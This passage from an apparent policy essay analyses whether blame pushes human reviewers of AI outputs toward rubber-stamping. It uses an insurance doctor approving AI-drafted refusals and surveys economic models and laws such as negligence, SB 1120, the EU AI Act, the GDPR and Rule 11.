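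- S = $20,000 is the penalty if they do, counting lost earnings and reputation.
- c = $15 is what five minutes of scrutiny costs her.
- r = $100 is what each rejection costs her, since she has to redo the case by hand and explain the delay.
- f = 0.03 is the share of good drafts that she wrongly rejects after scrutinising them.
- k is the share of S that she still suffers if she can show she was careful. With k = 1 the penalty is purely outcome-based, and with k = 0 she has a complete diligence defence.

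Her expected costs are then:

- Approve unread: pqS
- Scrutinise: c + r[pd + (1 − p)f] + k(1 − d)pqS
- Reject unread: r

The formula for scrutiny adds up the reviewer's effort, what she loses by rejecting outputs (rightly or wrongly) and the penalties for errors she misses, but it leaves out her conscience. If a doctor would feel terrible about a wrong refusal, her guilt is effectively a further penalty, even when nobody traces the error.

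| Case | Approve unread | Scrutinise | Reject unread | Cheapest for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good check (d = 0.5), k = 1 | $40.00 | $38.94 | $100.00 | Scrutinise |
| Weak check (d = 0.3), k = 1 | $40.00 | $46.54 | $100.00 | Approve unread |
| Weak check, k = 1, S = $100,000 | $200.00 | $158.54 | $100.00 | Reject unread |
| Weak check, k = 0.2 for proven care | $40.00 | $24.14 | $100.00 | Scrutinise |
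| Weak check, k = 0.2 for any signature | $8.00 | $24.14 | $100.00 | Approve unread |

With invented numbers, the table can show that each result is possible, but not how common it is.

### When the check is too weak

If scrutiny catches half of the errors, Shavell's prediction holds, but the reviewer comes out only about a dollar ahead by scrutinizing. If it catches 30%, she does better to approve without reading, even though the blame is the same. Under an outcome-based rule, scrutiny saves her only the penalties for the errors she catches, which come to d × pqS. At d = 0.3 that is $12, while the effort and the rejections cost her $18.54. With these numbers, she needs to catch about 47% of errors to break even.

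Claim 3 therefore holds only if careful review doesn't work very well, a premise that people who make the claim often leave out. Incomplete files, automation bias and decaying skill are reasons to believe this in some settings. Where review does work well, outcome-based blame can encourage it.

A weak check can still be worth doing. Suppose a wrong refusal causes $10,000 of damage, as in the earlier Learned Hand example. At d = 0.3, scrutiny costs $18.54 per draft and prevents an average of $60 of damage, so it leaves the doctor and the patients, taken together, better off. It leaves the doctor herself worse off because a missed error costs her only q × S, or $2,000 on average, a fifth of the damage it does.

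False alarms add to the problem. Of 1,000 drafts, 20 are wrong. At d = 0.3, she catches six of these but also rejects about 29 good drafts. A manager who looked only at her overrides would find the doctor mistaken five times out of six, even though her scrutiny is worth having.

The values are also too harsh for a doctor who clears three hundred drafts a day, since approving them all unread would bring her about three penalties a week. Suppose instead that only one missed error in a thousand is traced to her, so that she faces a penalty about once every eight months. Approving a draft unread then has an expected cost of 40 cents, and a five-minute check would cost more than it could save. Even if she read a draft and found it suspicious, she would do better to approve it. Such a draft has a 17% chance of being wrong, so approving it carries an expected penalty of $3.39, while rejecting it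 costs $100.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that shallow review of AI-written code becomes rational, "even for someone who intends to be careful", when the consequence of missing a defect feels remote. It also describes overreliance research in which participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. These conditions correspond to a lower c and a higher S in the model.

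### Why a bigger penalty may not help

When injurers sometimes escape paying, economists' standard remedy is to raise the damages. Shavell shows that if an injurer pays with probability q, multiplying the damages by 1/q makes the expected payment equal to the harm. If the harm is $10,000 and q is 0.1, the right penalty is $100,000.

That penalty makes approving drafts unread very expensive, as intended, but the doctor responds by rejecting every draft instead of checking them. Even a draft that has passed her check has about a 1.45% chance of being wrong, so approving it costs her $145 in expected penalties, while rejecting it costs $100. Since she would reject the draft whatever she found, she has no reason to read it.

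Whether blanket rejection is a bad outcome depends on whether the reviewer bears the full cost of each rejection. If the $100 she bears is the full cost, she is right to reject everything, because with drafts this unreliable and a check this weak, the insurer would do better to handle the cases by hand. Her choice is equivalent to Shavell's driver deciding to stay at home. But a rejection may also make a patient wait and a colleague work late. If these bring the full cost to $200, scrutiny has the lowest total cost, about $162, but she still rejects everything because she bears only half the cost of a rejection.

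With the weak check and no diligence defence, she approves unread if the penalty is below $30,900, scrutinises if it is between $30,900 and roughly $58,200, and rejects unread above that. Someone who wanted her to scrutinise would have to set the penalty within the middle range without knowing how good her check is or how often errors come to light. Severe blame can make scrutiny worthwhile, but too much can lead reviewers to reject outputs unread, a risk that people who say blame simply produces rubber-stamping tend to miss.

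A reviewer who rejects everything makes human oversight pointless, and a more general model suggests that oversight can also do harm. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, considers an organisation that sees an algorithm's prediction and can either act on it or hand the decision to a person who knows more about the case but has different priorities. Handing over the decision is strictly better only if the person's knowledge could lead to either choice and the organisation would agree with whichever choice resulted. The frightened doctor does not meet these conditions. Xu shows that always keeping a human in the loop can make some decisions worse than they would be with no human involved.

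Doctors who are free to choose their tools can avoid blame in a milder way, by not consulting the AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models a doctor who decides whether to use a tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients. The paper starts from a 2024 US federal rule that exposes healthcare providers to liability if they discriminate through their use of clinical algorithms. In the model, the doctor faces a penalty if she follows the tool for a disadvantaged patient and it is wrong. She responds by consulting it for fewer of those patients, so the patients the rule protects get less help from AI.

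At higher levels of liability, though, the doctor's use of the tool recovers, because its maker invests more in accuracy for that group. This supports blaming the user, since the pressure reaches the people who can fix the product. But it reaches them because the doctor can choose not to use the tool. Our insurance doctor doesn't have that choice, because her employer has already bought the system and put the drafts in her queue.

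### A defence for the careful

In the earlier example with the weak check and the $20,000 penalty, suppose that a doctor who can show she was careful bears only a fifth of the penalty. Scrutiny then costs her $24.14, much less than approving unread. Any reduction of more than about a quarter would be enough to make scrutiny the less costly choice.

The defence works because it protects her when she checks an output and still misses an error. Under the outcome-based rule, scrutiny saves her $12 in penalties, all of it from errors she catches. With the defence, it saves her $34.40, because she also escapes most of the penalty for the errors she misses. Scrutiny therefore becomes worthwhile for her at a penalty of about $10,800 instead of $30,900.

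Shavell finds the same thing in accident law. Someone who can't afford to pay for all the harm they cause has too little reason to be careful under strict liability. Under a negligence rule they may still have enough reason, because meeting the standard of care removes their liability. This matters for reviewers because few of them could pay for a death out of their own pockets.

So claim 3 is much more plausible if claim 2 is true. A weak check is worth the doctor's effort if people will take that effort into account, but otherwise it may not be.

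However, the defence has to depend on whether the reviewer checked the file. Suppose the insurer adds the line "I confirm that I have reviewed this file" to the form and treats a signature under it as proof of care. Approving a file unread now costs $8. Scrutiny cost $6.54 more than approving unread when there was no defence, and now it costs $16.14 more, so a diligence defence that requires only a signature is worse for patients than no defence.

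### When nobody can see the care

A tribunal that wants to reward care can produce nearly the same result. Suppose it accepts the careful doctor's account half of the time, because she kept notes on only some cases, and never believes a careless doctor. Scrutiny then costs $35.34 on average, which is still less than $40. Scrutiny remains the better choice as long as the tribunal recognises her care at least about three times in ten.

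Now suppose the tribunal also believes the careless doctor half the time, because both doctors submit the same database row and the same sincere-sounding statement. Both then get the same average discount. Approving unread costs $24 and scrutiny still costs $35.34, so the careless doctor is better off. A purely outcome-based rule with a $12,000 penalty would produce the same costs. The tribunal is applying a conduct-based rule, but because it can't tell careful conduct from careless, the doctor's incentives are those of an outcome-based rule with a smaller penalty.

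Shavell assumes in a footnote, for simplicity, that courts have no difficulty determining whether somebody took due care. But he notes in his concluding comments that people will often choose badly on anything the standard of care leaves out. If a tribunal can judge only what is in the record, such as a name, a time and a click, then reviewers have a reason to supply those things.

Slightly imperfect evidence may have the opposite effect. Shavell explains that when courts make small errors in judging care, people tend to take more care than the standard requires, to guard against being misjudged. A doctor in that position might spend half an hour on a file that needs ten minutes. Claim 3 therefore holds only if care is so hard to prove that taking it barely changes the verdict.

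Organisations can collect better evidence. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes random audits of government caseworkers to find those who approve recommendations faster than they could check them. If an official never overrides the system, or seems to override it at random, the paper treats that as evidence that there is no meaningful oversight. It suggests requiring written reasons for the highest-stakes decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking reviewers for reasons when they agree with the system as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements.

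Measures like these are better at exposing carelessness than at proving care. A ten-second approval of a forty-page file is strong evidence of carelessness, but a reviewer who takes twenty minutes may have spent some of them on something else. A reviewer who knows that managers watch override rates can reject a few drafts for show and have a language model write her reasons. An auditor who decides a sample of the cases again from scratch is harder to fool, because this measures the errors themselves. Such audits also raise q without a patient having to be harmed first, so a smaller penalty can create the same incentive.

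### Mistakes made against the system's advice

So far, a doctor who wrongly overrides the algorithm has borne only the effort of rejecting its advice. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) study what happens when people face an extra penalty for mistakes they make by going against an algorithm's advice. They give several possible reasons for this penalty. A bad outcome after a deviation may trigger an audit. An American doctor accused of malpractice has to show that she didn't depart from accepted practice, which may be harder if she departed from the algorithm's advice. A manager who makes a bad hire can explain the decision more easily if the assessment software also recommended the candidate.

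In their model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as ordering a medical test or skipping it. Let u be the loss from an unneeded test and m the loss from a missed disease. A doctor who weighs these losses properly orders the test when the chance of disease is above u/(u + m). With u = 1 and m = 9 (invented numbers again), her threshold is 10%. If the algorithm recommends the test, she suffers an extra penalty e if she skips it and the patient is ill. Her threshold then drops to u/(u + m + e), which is 5% if e = 10. If she puts a patient's risk at 7%, having already counted the recommendation as evidence, she orders the test even though she believes it isn't worth doing.

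McLaughlin and Spiess prove that people follow the recommendation more often, or at least no less often, as the extra penalty grows. In the limit, they deviate only when they are certain, so they never deviate by mistake. Decisions get worse because the organisation loses what the person knew and the algorithm didn't, and they can end up worse than if there had been no recommendation. Without the extra penalty this can't happen in the model, because a recommendation that people interpret correctly is at worst useless.

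In one draft's model, a small extra penalty is enough to change the doctor's choice. When her check catches half of the errors, scrutiny costs her $1.06 less on average than approving unread. But about three-quarters of her overrides are false alarms, so if each false alarm costs her an extra $50, the average cost of scrutiny rises to $40.41 and approving unread becomes cheaper. Experiments with mock jurors have tested whether people do judge mistakes made against AI advice more harshly.

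McLaughlin and Spiess assume their decision-maker gets her own information without any effort, so their result applies to people who know better but follow the machine anyway, not to people who don't read the file. The two behaviors are connected, because reviewers have little reason to look for problems they won't dare to act on.

They also expect the extra penalties to be lopsided, since a doctor may well be sued for skipping a needed test but is unlikely to be sued for ordering a needless one. That would push people to follow cautious advice in particular, so the model doesn't predict that they will approve everything. And if a reviewer's priorities were already wrong, pressure to follow the algorithm may improve her decisions.

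The same behaviour can arise without any threat of punishment. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive it from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If people treat the recommended action as their starting point, doing worse than the recommendation feels like a loss, and they will avoid it even if nobody is watching. Reviewers who defer too much to an algorithm are therefore not necessarily afraid of blame.

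They propose that the algorithm make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. The person then has nothing to deviate from and uses her own judgement. They show that a system that withholds recommendations in well-chosen cases can do at least as well as the human or the machine alone, as long as withholding one carries no extra penalty of its own. For the insurer, this would mean sending the doctor some borderline cases without a draft.

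### Pay for volume

The cost of scrutiny, c, depends partly on how the insurer pays the doctor. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. If a factory pays by the piece and can't measure quality, workers may make more pieces of lower quality. Critics fear that teachers paid according to their pupils' scores in basic skills will neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

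If a worker can divide a single pool of effort between two tasks as she likes, she puts each additional minute into whichever task pays more for it. She will therefore do both only if they pay the same at the margin. When nobody can measure the second task, its rate of pay is zero, so she will do both only if the rate for the first is also zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a builder who is renovating a house. The customer can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. Among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a share tied to measured performance, the best has no bonus for finishing on time, because any bonus would draw all of his effort towards speed. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk, although aversion to risk is the usual reason economists give for fixed wages.

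Suppose the insurer pays the doctor a bonus for clearing the day's queue on time, and each five-minute reading reduces that bonus by an average of $15, which accounts for all of c. If the insurer abolished the bonus, scrutiny with the weak check would cost her $31.54 instead of $46.54, and she would do better to read the file, even with the same outcome-based penalty and still no diligence defence. Promotion would work the same way if it went to the doctors who cleared the most cases.

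The fixed-wage result relies on the assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and don't mind which tasks they spend it on. A fixed salary lets a conscientious doctor read carefully without losing money, but it gives a lazy one no reason to do so. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the hard-to-measure ones. For instance, an insurer could pay some staff by volume to assemble complete files, and pay a salary to the doctors who judge the files.

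Volume pay contributes to superficial sign-off, but it is also a rival to blame as an explanation, because it produces ten-second approvals even in an organisation that never blames anybody. Penalties for bad outcomes might counteract that effect, because they measure quality, though poorly. With the weak check and q = 0.1, a doctor who approves everything unread receives about 2 penalties per thousand drafts, and one who scrutinises everything receives about 1.4. It would take many thousands of drafts to tell the two apart reliably. Testing whether blame itself encourages superficial approval would require comparing reviewers who have the same pay and the same queue but face different consequences.

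The insurer controls most of the quantities in the model. It decides how complete the files are, how many approvals to audit, how burdensome a rejection is for the doctor, how to pay her and how many drafts to send. Shavell's two main reasons for making employers pay for harm their employees cause are that the employer may know more about how to reduce the risk and that it can afford to pay. Both apply here, and his original objection is much stronger when applied to the insurer than to the doctor. An insurer that pays for every wrong refusal has a reason to improve the files and drop the bonus. If it can clear itself by producing the doctor's signature, it has much less reason to do either.

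## What laws and professional rules attach to a reviewer's name

Courts, licensing boards and regulators differ on whether an insurer can clear itself by producing a doctor's signature. For claim 2, the relevant question about each rule is whether the quality of the review changes the consequence.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a duty of care, which a person can meet by doing reasonable work, from an absolute duty, which applies regardless of the effort, time or cost involved. Most of the duties that a reviewer owes personally are duties of care, so the rules as written initially seem to count against claim 2.

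### Negligence and the two refusals

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how English law handles harm from AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the statement is not binding, but Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have widely cited the group's earlier statements.

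Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the taskforce's statement to medicine. The Bolam test, which compares a doctor with responsible colleagues, is likely to remain central. A doctor who doesn't understand the AI tool, or doesn't properly oversee its output, risks being found negligent. If she reasonably relied on a wrong output, the defence will argue that she breached no duty, and if the court agrees, the claim against her fails. A radiologist could also be negligent for not using a tool that is good at finding tumours.

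If English law applied to the insurance doctor's two refusals and she owed the patients a duty of care, negligence would be a conduct-based consequence, because it would depend on how carefully she reviewed each draft. She would probably be negligent in the nine o'clock refusal, which she approved in ten seconds, but probably not in the eleven o'clock one, on which she spent twenty minutes.

Under the Bolam test, if responsible doctors everywhere approve AI drafts in ten seconds, a ten-second approval starts to look like accepted practice. A later case, Bolitho, limits this by letting a court reject a professional opinion that doesn't withstand logical analysis.

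Negligence law can also let a careless reviewer off, because the patient has to prove that the carelessness caused the harm. If the doctor had approved the eleven o'clock draft in ten seconds too, her review would have been indefensible, but a careful reading wouldn't have revealed the missing notes either. The claim would probably fail unless a reasonable doctor would have phoned the clinic. So the law distinguishes careful from careless review only where careful review would have prevented the harm. Clyde & Co add that causation may be hard to prove if nobody can recreate the output the AI would have given with proper use.

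American malpractice law likewise compares a doctor with reasonably competent colleagues, but many American patients could not use it against the insurance doctor. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, displaces state-law claims for damages when an employer-sponsored health plan refuses coverage. The patient can usually recover little more than the refused benefit. This largely protects the insurance doctor from damages however badly she reviewed the case, which is the reverse of liability absorption. It does not protect a doctor who treats the patient and follows a bad AI recommendation.

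### What the employer pays for and what stays with the doctor

An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's negligent use of AI, but not for the AI system's own mistakes, because the system has no legal personality and so can't be negligent. A patient who wants to hold the employer vicariously liable therefore has to claim that an employee was negligent.

Hospitals run by the UK's National Health Service (NHS) also owe patients a non-delegable duty of care, which means a hospital that gives work to someone else is still responsible if that person does it carelessly. Clyde & Co thinks a hospital is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the AI tool was defective.

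English hospital doctors rarely need to worry about paying damages themselves. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, published guidance on AI in September 2026. Its cover applies even if a member of staff used a tool that the hospital had not approved, provided they used it to treat NHS patients as part of their job. It doesn't cover the defence of a criminal charge of gross negligence. Doctors in private practice have to arrange their own indemnity.

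A malpractice claim can have more than financial consequences for a doctor. In the United States, a body that pays a claim on behalf of a named doctor must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register. Hospitals must check the register before they let a doctor practise there, and every two years afterwards. The payment must be reported even if no one has established that the doctor was careless, and the statute provides that a settlement creates no presumption of malpractice. This makes the report closer to an outcome-based consequence than anything in negligence law. It also depends on whom the claim names, since there is usually no report if the patient sues only the hospital.

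A doctor's job may be even less secure. In nearly every US state, a private employer can dismiss an employee without showing a good reason, so the insurer can dismiss the doctor over a wrong refusal without asking how long she spent on the file. British employees who qualify for protection can challenge an unfair dismissal, and a tribunal then considers whether the employer acted reasonably. Claim 2 is therefore most likely to be true of discipline by American employers, which leaves few public records.

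### Licensing boards

A licensing board can discipline a careless reviewer who harmed nobody. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted guidance on AI in clinical practice. Under that guidance, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why. Following one without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who overrides the AI should record the reasons.

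Under that guidance, the ten-second approval is a lapse even if the draft was right. But it also makes the doctor ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for harm that results, without spelling out an exception for doctors who were careful. The guidance doesn't bind the state boards, so its effect depends on how each board reads it. The UK's pharmacy regulator has taken a similar position on judgement. Its April 2026 statement requires AI to support professional judgement rather than replace it, according to the summary in Chambers and Partners' *What are the risks of using AI in pharmacy*.

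In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeal court held that the state medical board has authority over a doctor who reviews paperwork for an insurer. John Murphy, an insurer's medical director, had refused to authorise a gallbladder operation. The surgeon operated anyway and complained to the board, which sent Murphy a letter of concern. Murphy argued unsuccessfully that he had made an insurance decision, not a medical one. Courts elsewhere have not all agreed with the ruling. The case did not involve AI, but the insurance doctor is in Murphy's position every time she approves an AI-drafted refusal.

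### The liability sink and the reply to it

According to the liability sink argument, the doctor is easier to sue than the software company. Lawton and colleagues add that she can't easily pass the cost on. Under English law, she can seek a contribution from the company, but she would have to prove that the company was itself liable, and it may have excluded such claims by contract. She may also lack the information to judge the output. In their example, the doctor doesn't know that a tool that recommends diabetes treatment is less accurate for some ethnic groups.

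Fotheringham and Smith go further in *Accidental injustice*, where they say courts in England and Wales would probably hold clinicians *solely* negligent for harm arising from software defects. The Taskforce's statement offers some support for this. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, it finds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. In Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn*, the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen says that American patients may struggle to show that an AI product was at fault, and that the companies involved may blame each other or have already reallocated liability by contract.

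These arguments are about who gets sued, and they don't show that a doctor who reviewed carefully would lose. If she took reasonable care, there is also no fault of hers for her employer to pay for. The liability sink therefore supports claim 1 in civil law but gives little support to claim 2.

Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) includes a hypothetical case in which a 69-year-old woman taking warfarin, a blood thinner, has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI system recommends a higher dose and her GP follows it. A week later she has a serious bleed and needs surgery. Medical Protection warns that the GP could be wholly liable. Under the Bolam test, though, that would depend on whether a responsible GP who knew about the illness would have raised the dose, which is unclear from the example. Medical Protection is a defence organisation with an interest in reform,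 and it acknowledges that the number and nature of real AI claims may not be clear for years.

The reply has its own weakness, because nobody knows how much checking counts as reasonable. NHS Resolution tells clinicians they should "always check" an AI result before making a clinical decision. If a court took that literally, it could treat every missed error as proof of an inadequate check. Htin describes this as a trap in which a regulator, by requiring a task people can't reliably perform, effectively requires them to breach their duty.

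But Htin's reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. A hospital may buy an AI tool because it detects patterns in scans that no person can see. The burden of checking such an output is close to infinite, so under the Learned Hand formula, skipping the check would not be negligent. NHS Resolution says that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for work with AI tools, so either reading remains possible.

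In the meantime, lawyers recommend keeping written records. NHS Resolution advises recording the reasons for following or overriding an AI recommendation. The law firm Clyde & Co recommends that a doctor who consults a chatbot record why she used it, what prompt she gave it, how she applied the answer to the patient and why she agreed with it. Such records would help protect a careful doctor in a very few cases, but they would take time in every case.

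Lawton and colleagues would rather change what the AI produces. The diabetes tool could predict how the patient would do on each treatment, instead of recommending insulin, and leave the doctor and patient to discuss the options. The doctor would still be liable for the decision. They think she should be more comfortable with that liability because she would understand the decision and have made it herself.

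### Laws that require a person to decide

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the law closest to the running example. It allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. A ten-second approval based on a two-line summary can hardly meet that requirement.

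SB 1120's duties bind the insurer. The state regulator can penalise a health plan that breaks them, and a wilful violation by the plan is a crime. The law creates no separate penalty for the reviewing doctor. But an older provision in the same part of California's health code requires a refusal sent to the treating doctor to name the professional responsible for it and give their telephone number.

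Arizona passed a similar law that took effect in mid-2026. A medical director must individually review a denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Neither state limits how many denials a doctor may review in a day. Porter and colleagues suggest that a responsibility should be achievable with the support available and should not conflict with a person's other tasks. A queue of three hundred drafts meets neither condition, but the statutes let the insurer decide how long the queue is.

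The EU AI Act also puts its duties on organisations. Article 14 requires a company that builds a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that breaks this rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

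Neither article penalises an employee who oversees badly, but a self-employed professional who uses a high-risk system at work can be a deployer herself, and then the duties are hers. The final text is also better for overseers than the 2021 draft. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticised the draft for mentioning competence, training and authority only in its preamble, which was not binding.

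Companies don't have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In an opinion column, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody explains how to comply with the oversight requirement or how regulators will enforce it. The rules may not cover a private insurer's refusals of claims at all. The list includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, and public authorities' decisions about healthcare, but it doesn't clearly include a private insurer's decisions on individual claims.

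Such laws probably achieve little by requiring a human. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stressed the official's discretion to depart from it, and some required oversight to be "meaningful". Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't meet them. The presence of a human can also make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit that justification to public review.

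A case from Michigan suggests that human review can reduce errors but still leave far too many. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not account for the whole difference.

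### What the human is there to do

Crootof and colleagues survey existing laws, mostly American, and conclude that lawmakers rarely say why they want a human involved. They identify nine possible roles:

- correcting errors, including bias
- keeping a system safe when it breaks down
- giving reasons for a decision
- respecting the dignity of the person affected
- carrying legal or moral responsibility
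- standing in as evidence that somebody did something about the risk
- slowing the process down
- preserving a job
- helping people use the system

The powers a human reviewer needs depend on the reviewer's role. A reviewer who corrects errors has to be able to change the result. One who explains decisions needs to understand how the system reached them but need not be able to change them. Crootof and colleagues suggest that "mere powerless presence" may be enough for a reviewer whose role is to absorb liability.

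They argue that if the law holds the nearest human liable, a designer benefits from including one, whether or not that person can affect the outcome. A diagnostic tool that leaves the final decision to a doctor carries less risk for its maker than one that diagnoses patients itself. English law seems to create a similar incentive. Pinsent Masons report the Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when operating autonomously.

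Including a human can also spare a company some regulation. In the United States, software that supports a clinician's decision can avoid review as a medical device if the clinician can independently check the basis for its recommendations. Duke University's team worked with regulators to make sure that Sepsis Watch, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, qualified for this exemption. That isn't improper, and the clinician may be very useful, but the exemption depends on what the makers intend and what the software lets the clinician review, not on whether a busy clinician reviews it.

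Crootof and colleagues don't count how many companies add a human for these reasons, so their examples show only that the law can reward companies for doing so. They recommend that lawmakers specify the human's role and regulate the whole system, including its design, training and staffing. A company that refused to state the role, or misstated it, could face a fine or a presumption of bad faith in court.

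### Rules that look past the signature

European data-protection law already discounts token review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. Under official guidance from 2018, human oversight must be more than "a token gesture" to take a decision outside this restriction. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidance rejects some scholars' reading of "solely", under which a company could avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve".

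SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

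The ruling places duties on the organisation that runs the algorithm and none on the bank employee. The organisation must have a legal basis for the automated decision and must usually let people contest it and obtain human intervention. The court didn't examine how carefully anyone at the bank had read the file, and a conscientious employee who nearly always agreed with the score might not have changed the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, partly to make it easier to justify automated decisions that a contract requires. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes the test statutory, and it turns on whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

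The revised EU Product Liability Directive addresses the difficulty of suing the software company by treating software as a product, even when it is sold without hardware. This makes it subject to strict liability. Medical Protection explains that the manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise from later updates and can't exclude its liability by contract. If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it if the claimant shows it is likely.

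The Directive also prevents the manufacturer of a defective tool from reducing what it owes the patient by arguing that someone else, such as a doctor who signed off carelessly, contributed to the harm. The patient can still sue the doctor for negligence, and may well sue both. The Directive makes the liability sink less attractive by adding another defendant who can pay.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Medical Protection expects it to apply in Northern Ireland too. In the rest of the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't seem to cover software on its own, so AI built into a scanner may count as a product, while a chatbot probably doesn't. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, is reviewing this. The National Commission into the Regulation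 of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations in September, and the government will respond separately.

### Immunity, and whether it makes people careless

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives immunity to the "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could drive while an approved self-driving feature controls the car. That person commits no offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously while the feature is engaged. The company behind the feature answers to the regulator for how the car drives. Under a 2018 law, the vehicle's insurer compensates the victims of a crash and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

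The immunity has limits. The user-in-charge must remain fit to drive and must take over if the car issues a "transition demand". Someone who ignores the demand loses the immunity when the time allowed for taking over runs out, and that time must be long enough for a person to prepare and take control. Lawton and colleagues mention that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. The Act is meant to stop an approved system from shifting responsibility to a person that late. The immunity doesn't cover people using ordinary driver assistance, who must still watch the road. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so the immunity hasn't yet been tested in practice.

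Shavell's analysis supports, in general, the objection that people who can't be punished will take less care. But the Act removes the threat of punishment for lapses in passive monitoring, which people do badly even when they face punishment. Users can still be prosecuted for ignoring a clear demand to take over, which a person can respond to. The Act also puts pressure on the company, which can improve the software. One real drawback is that a drowsy user might still miss the demand.

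Legal protection for companies raises the same objection. Htin reports that a Texas law offers AI developers a safe harbour if they follow a recognised risk-management framework. If a developer can qualify by assembling the right documents, it has a reason to concentrate on paperwork rather than on managing risk.

The user-in-charge model doesn't transfer easily to the insurance doctor. The user-in-charge can stop paying attention because the car will alert them when they need to take over. The doctor gets no such alert when a draft is wrong, since it looks just like a right one, and her job is to tell them apart. An immunity that covered everything she approved would remove her legal reason to read the file. A narrower immunity could cover only errors that a careful reading would not have revealed. Negligence law already gives her roughly that protection for the eleven o'clock refusal, provided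 she can show what she did for twenty minutes.

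## Court sanctions for unchecked AI-written filings

A lawyer who signs an AI-written brief is in much the same position as the insurance doctor, but judges usually publish their reasons when they punish a lawyer. When lawyers ask chatbots for supporting cases, the chatbots sometimes invent cases with plausible names, dates and quotations. Judges call these hallucinations. Their orders often record who used the AI, who read the draft and who had to pay.

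### What a signature certifies

In US federal civil cases, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who presents a filing certifies that its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A judge who finds a breach can penalise the lawyer, the firm or the client, but only as much as is needed to deter a repetition.

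Sanctions under Rule 11 therefore depend on the signer's conduct. A lawyer who looked up every case and still misread one may well have complied. The US Supreme Court has called the signer's responsibility personal and "nondelegable", which means that signers can't excuse themselves by pointing to a colleague who was meant to check, though they still owe only a reasonable inquiry.

Courts differ on how serious a lapse must be to justify sanctions. The federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania requires only negligence. The one that covers Alabama requires something "akin to contempt" if the judge, rather than the other side, raised the matter. Rule 11 also makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' breaches, except in "exceptional circumstances".

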